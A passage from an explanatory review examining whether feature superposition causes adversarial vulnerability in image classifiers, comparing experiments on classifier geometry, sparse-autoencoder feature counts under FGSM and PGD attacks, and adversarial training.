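The arrangement also affects whether an attack on one network works on another. When the input features were independent, networks trained from different starting weights arranged their classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the features occurred together in a regular pattern, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

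### Overlap at the classifier of real networks

Testing the idea on photographs is harder because nobody knows a network's true features. Stevinson and colleagues therefore used the final classifier, where each class's weights give a known direction. They inserted a narrow layer before the classifier to force the class directions to overlap, and trained vision transformers, ResNet-50s and another type of network on several datasets.

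They then compared two profiles for each attack. The input profile uses the gradients at the clean image to estimate how much the perturbation changes each class's score. The geometric profile, $w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s)$ for each class $c$, depends only on the classifier's weights. The correlations below are for CIFAR-10 attacks at 2/255 and exclude the original and target classes. The last two columns come from a separate set of training runs.

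| Width of the layer | Average overlap, transformer | Correlation, transformer | Correlation, ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy, transformer | Accuracy under attack, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The classifier's geometry clearly shapes how an attack affects the scores of other classes. For example, an attack from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse". But the high correlations in narrow layers are partly unavoidable. By the chain rule, the input profile equals $w_c \cdot \Delta h$, where $\Delta h$ is the estimated change in the narrow layer. In a layer with two neurons, $\Delta h$ has only two numbers, which determine all the changes in score, so any attack that moves the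 image roughly from the original class towards the target will produce a high correlation.

The accuracy figures are a more direct test, and they provide no evidence that overlap makes the transformers more vulnerable. With a width of 10, the class directions barely overlap, yet accuracy under attack is only 13.8%. Of the images that the network classifies correctly without an attack, it still classifies 20% correctly under attack at a width of 2 and 15% at a width of 10. Accuracy under attack stays roughly the same across widths, which Stevinson and colleagues cite as evidence that vulnerability doesn't just reflect a loss of capacity. It also means that overlap at the classifier can't be the main cause here, unlike in the toy task, where removing the overlap removed the attacks.

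Su and colleagues' collapsed ResNet-18 supports this. PGD fooled it almost every time, even though its penultimate layer had 512 neurons for only ten classes, so the classes didn't need to share directions. If superposition explains that vulnerability, the relevant overlap must be among features in earlier layers.

Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. Shi, Li and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (September 2026) and concluded that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that it is still unclear how common the mechanism is in deep networks. They point out that the experiments on image classifiers use the classifier's own class directions as features and don't test features recovered from intermediate layers.

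### Estimating features in intermediate layers

The usual tool for recovering such features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of one layer. It turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer vector $z$, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from it:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b), \qquad \hat x = W_{dec}\,z, \qquad \text{loss} = \|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i| .$$

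The last term penalises activity in $z$, so the SAE learns to rebuild each vector from as few entries as possible. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a direction that estimates one feature, which is active when its entry in $z$ is above zero. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries. An SAE with three entries, trained on clean activations from the layer in the wheel example, should find roughly the wheel, fur and leaf directions.

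Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on the four main stages of ResNet-18 networks. Each SAE had eight times as many entries as its layer had channels. The widths listed for these stages, from 256 to 2,048 channels, are those of a ResNet-50, so either the network or the widths were probably misreported. With the same number of active entries, the SAEs rebuilt the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no other hypothesis for the cause.

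Another plausible explanation is that adversarial training confines a layer's activations to fewer directions. A few SAE entries could then rebuild them well whether or not the network's features overlap. Shi and colleagues also note that nobody has tested the possible confounds of this measure.

### More active features on attacked images

If attacks work by activating many overlapping features, attacked images should have more active features than clean ones. Gorton and Lewis counted the active features in 100,000 attacked images and 100,000 clean ones. The ratios in the table are based on their average counts.

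| Layer | Clean | FGSM | PGD | FGSM ÷ clean | PGD ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 | 1.29 | 1.28 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 | 1.03 | 1.39 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 | 1.02 | 2.79 |

The count rises moderately through the third stage under PGD, then jumps to 2.8 times its clean value. Under FGSM, it starts out higher but is almost back to normal by the last stage. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a many-step attack can better exploit the interference that builds up with depth.

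The FGSM result may count against that account. If the FGSM images fooled the network, they did so without extra active features in the last stage, but if most of them failed, the low ratio is weak evidence about successful attacks. Gorton and Lewis don't report the success rates, which would show which case applies.

### Would any unfamiliar image raise the count?

An SAE learns to describe clean activations with few active features, and it may need more for other activations. The wheel example shows how this can happen. After again subtracting 0.5 from each reading, a clean wheel image with activations (1, 0) has one active feature, while an unfamiliar image with activations (0.87, 0.5), halfway between wheel and fur, has two. Random noise or a photograph from another dataset could produce the same activations, so the increase does not require an attack.

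Larger activations have a similar effect. If the wheel image's activations double to (2, 0), the readings become 2, 1 and 1, and all three features count as active although the image still shows only a wheel. PGD keeps perturbing an image up to the allowed limit, so part of the jump in the last stage may come from larger activations.

Gorton and Lewis compare attacked images only with clean ones. To attribute the extra features to interference, one would also need feature counts for images with random noise of the same size as the attack, ordinary blurred or unusual photographs, and clean images whose activations have been scaled to match those of the attacked images.

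Stevinson and colleagues included random noise in a preliminary experiment with SAEs on a CLIP vision transformer, but they present the feature counts as exploratory plots and draw no firm conclusions. They also ran images through the network after replacing one layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them. In the last layer they tested, this lowered accuracy on clean images from 100% to 86% and raised it on attacked images from 0% to 11%. The reconstruction therefore omits some of the information the network uses and some of what the attack adds.

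The features an SAE finds also may not be ones the network uses. Shi and colleagues describe SAEs that scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values.

The large jump under PGD suggests that attacked images have unusual activations in the last stage, as Dong and colleagues also found. It is much weaker evidence that overlapping features cause them.

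### Adversarial training does not always reduce superposition

If overlap causes vulnerability, making a network robust should reduce it. In December 2025, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this with a different measure. They calculate each SAE feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation over many images, and turn the shares into an effective number of features:

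$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons. Four features with equal shares give $F = 4$. If one has 70% of the activation and the others 10% each, $F$ is only about 2.6. In a layer with two neurons, $\psi$ would be 2 in the first case and 1.3 in the second, and a value above 1 indicates superposition. In toy networks with known features, the measure correlated at 0.94 with the true degree of superposition.

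Adversarial training raised the number of effective features to as much as twice its original value on simple two-class tasks, and lowered it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the last two stages grew up to fourfold. This late gain disappeared when Bereska and colleagues cut the network to a quarter of its width.

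They conclude that robust networks with spare capacity add features, while those short of capacity drop some. This contradicts the simple prediction that robustness always requires less superposition. It also seems to conflict with Gorton and Lewis, whose reconstructions suggest less superposition after adversarial training, although the two groups used different measures and datasets.

Bereska and colleagues' measure depends on the SAE's settings and on the images used, and they recommend it for comparisons rather than literal counts. A higher count also doesn't mean more harmful interference, because the new features' overlaps could be small or negative. They also report that the gap between clean and attacked images varies unpredictably and is sometimes negligible, which is another reason to interpret the jump in the last stage cautiously.

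### Where the two explanations conflict

Fragile patterns explain the relabelling experiment more easily than overlapping features do. In the wheel example, an attack towards "wheel" adds a little fur and leaf to the image. A new network trained on such images would learn to label fur and leaf together as "wheel", which would not help it recognise photographs of real wheels. The training might still help if the new network happened to store the three features with the same overlaps.

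Gorton and Lewis propose an explanation along these lines, in which attacks contain interfering combinations of useful features. This is plausible because the overlaps between class directions in Stevinson and colleagues' transformers were very similar across different starting weights. But Ilyas and colleagues found that other architectures could also learn from perturbations computed on a ResNet-50. For interference to explain this, the overlaps in intermediate layers would have to be similar across architectures, which none of these researchers tested.

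The transfer of attacks between networks doesn't favour either explanation. Two networks may be vulnerable to the same attack because they learned the same fragile patterns or because they arranged their features in the same way. Crawford and colleagues' score has the same ambiguity, since it classifies an attack as using patterns in the data whenever the attack also affects other copies of the network.

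The papers disagree most sharply about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragility mainly to the pattern itself and how easily a small perturbation can change it. Stevinson and colleagues attribute it to how the network represents the pattern, so the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another. Crawford and colleagues' results suggest that the data and the network both matter. Training on images rebuilt from robust features improved robustness at 3/255 without changing the architecture. At 8/255, however, over 90% of the successful attacks again used patterns that other copies shared, so the network had apparently learned fragile features from images meant to exclude them.

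Both mechanisms could easily operate in the same network. An attack might add a faint but real cat texture, and overlaps with other features might then amplify the response to it. Interference could also explain some of the bugs, because attacks that depend on one network's particular arrangement of features wouldn't transfer to other networks. Crawford and colleagues instead link bugs to sharp dips in the loss around an image, which doesn't rule out interference.

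Measuring where activations move can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict that an attacked image moves towards its target's class mean, and both are compatible with directions shared by attacks on the same target. A decisive experiment would reduce the overlap in a deep network's intermediate layers without changing its training data, then check whether the network became harder to fool. Gorton and Lewis say that no method for doing this in real networks exists yet.
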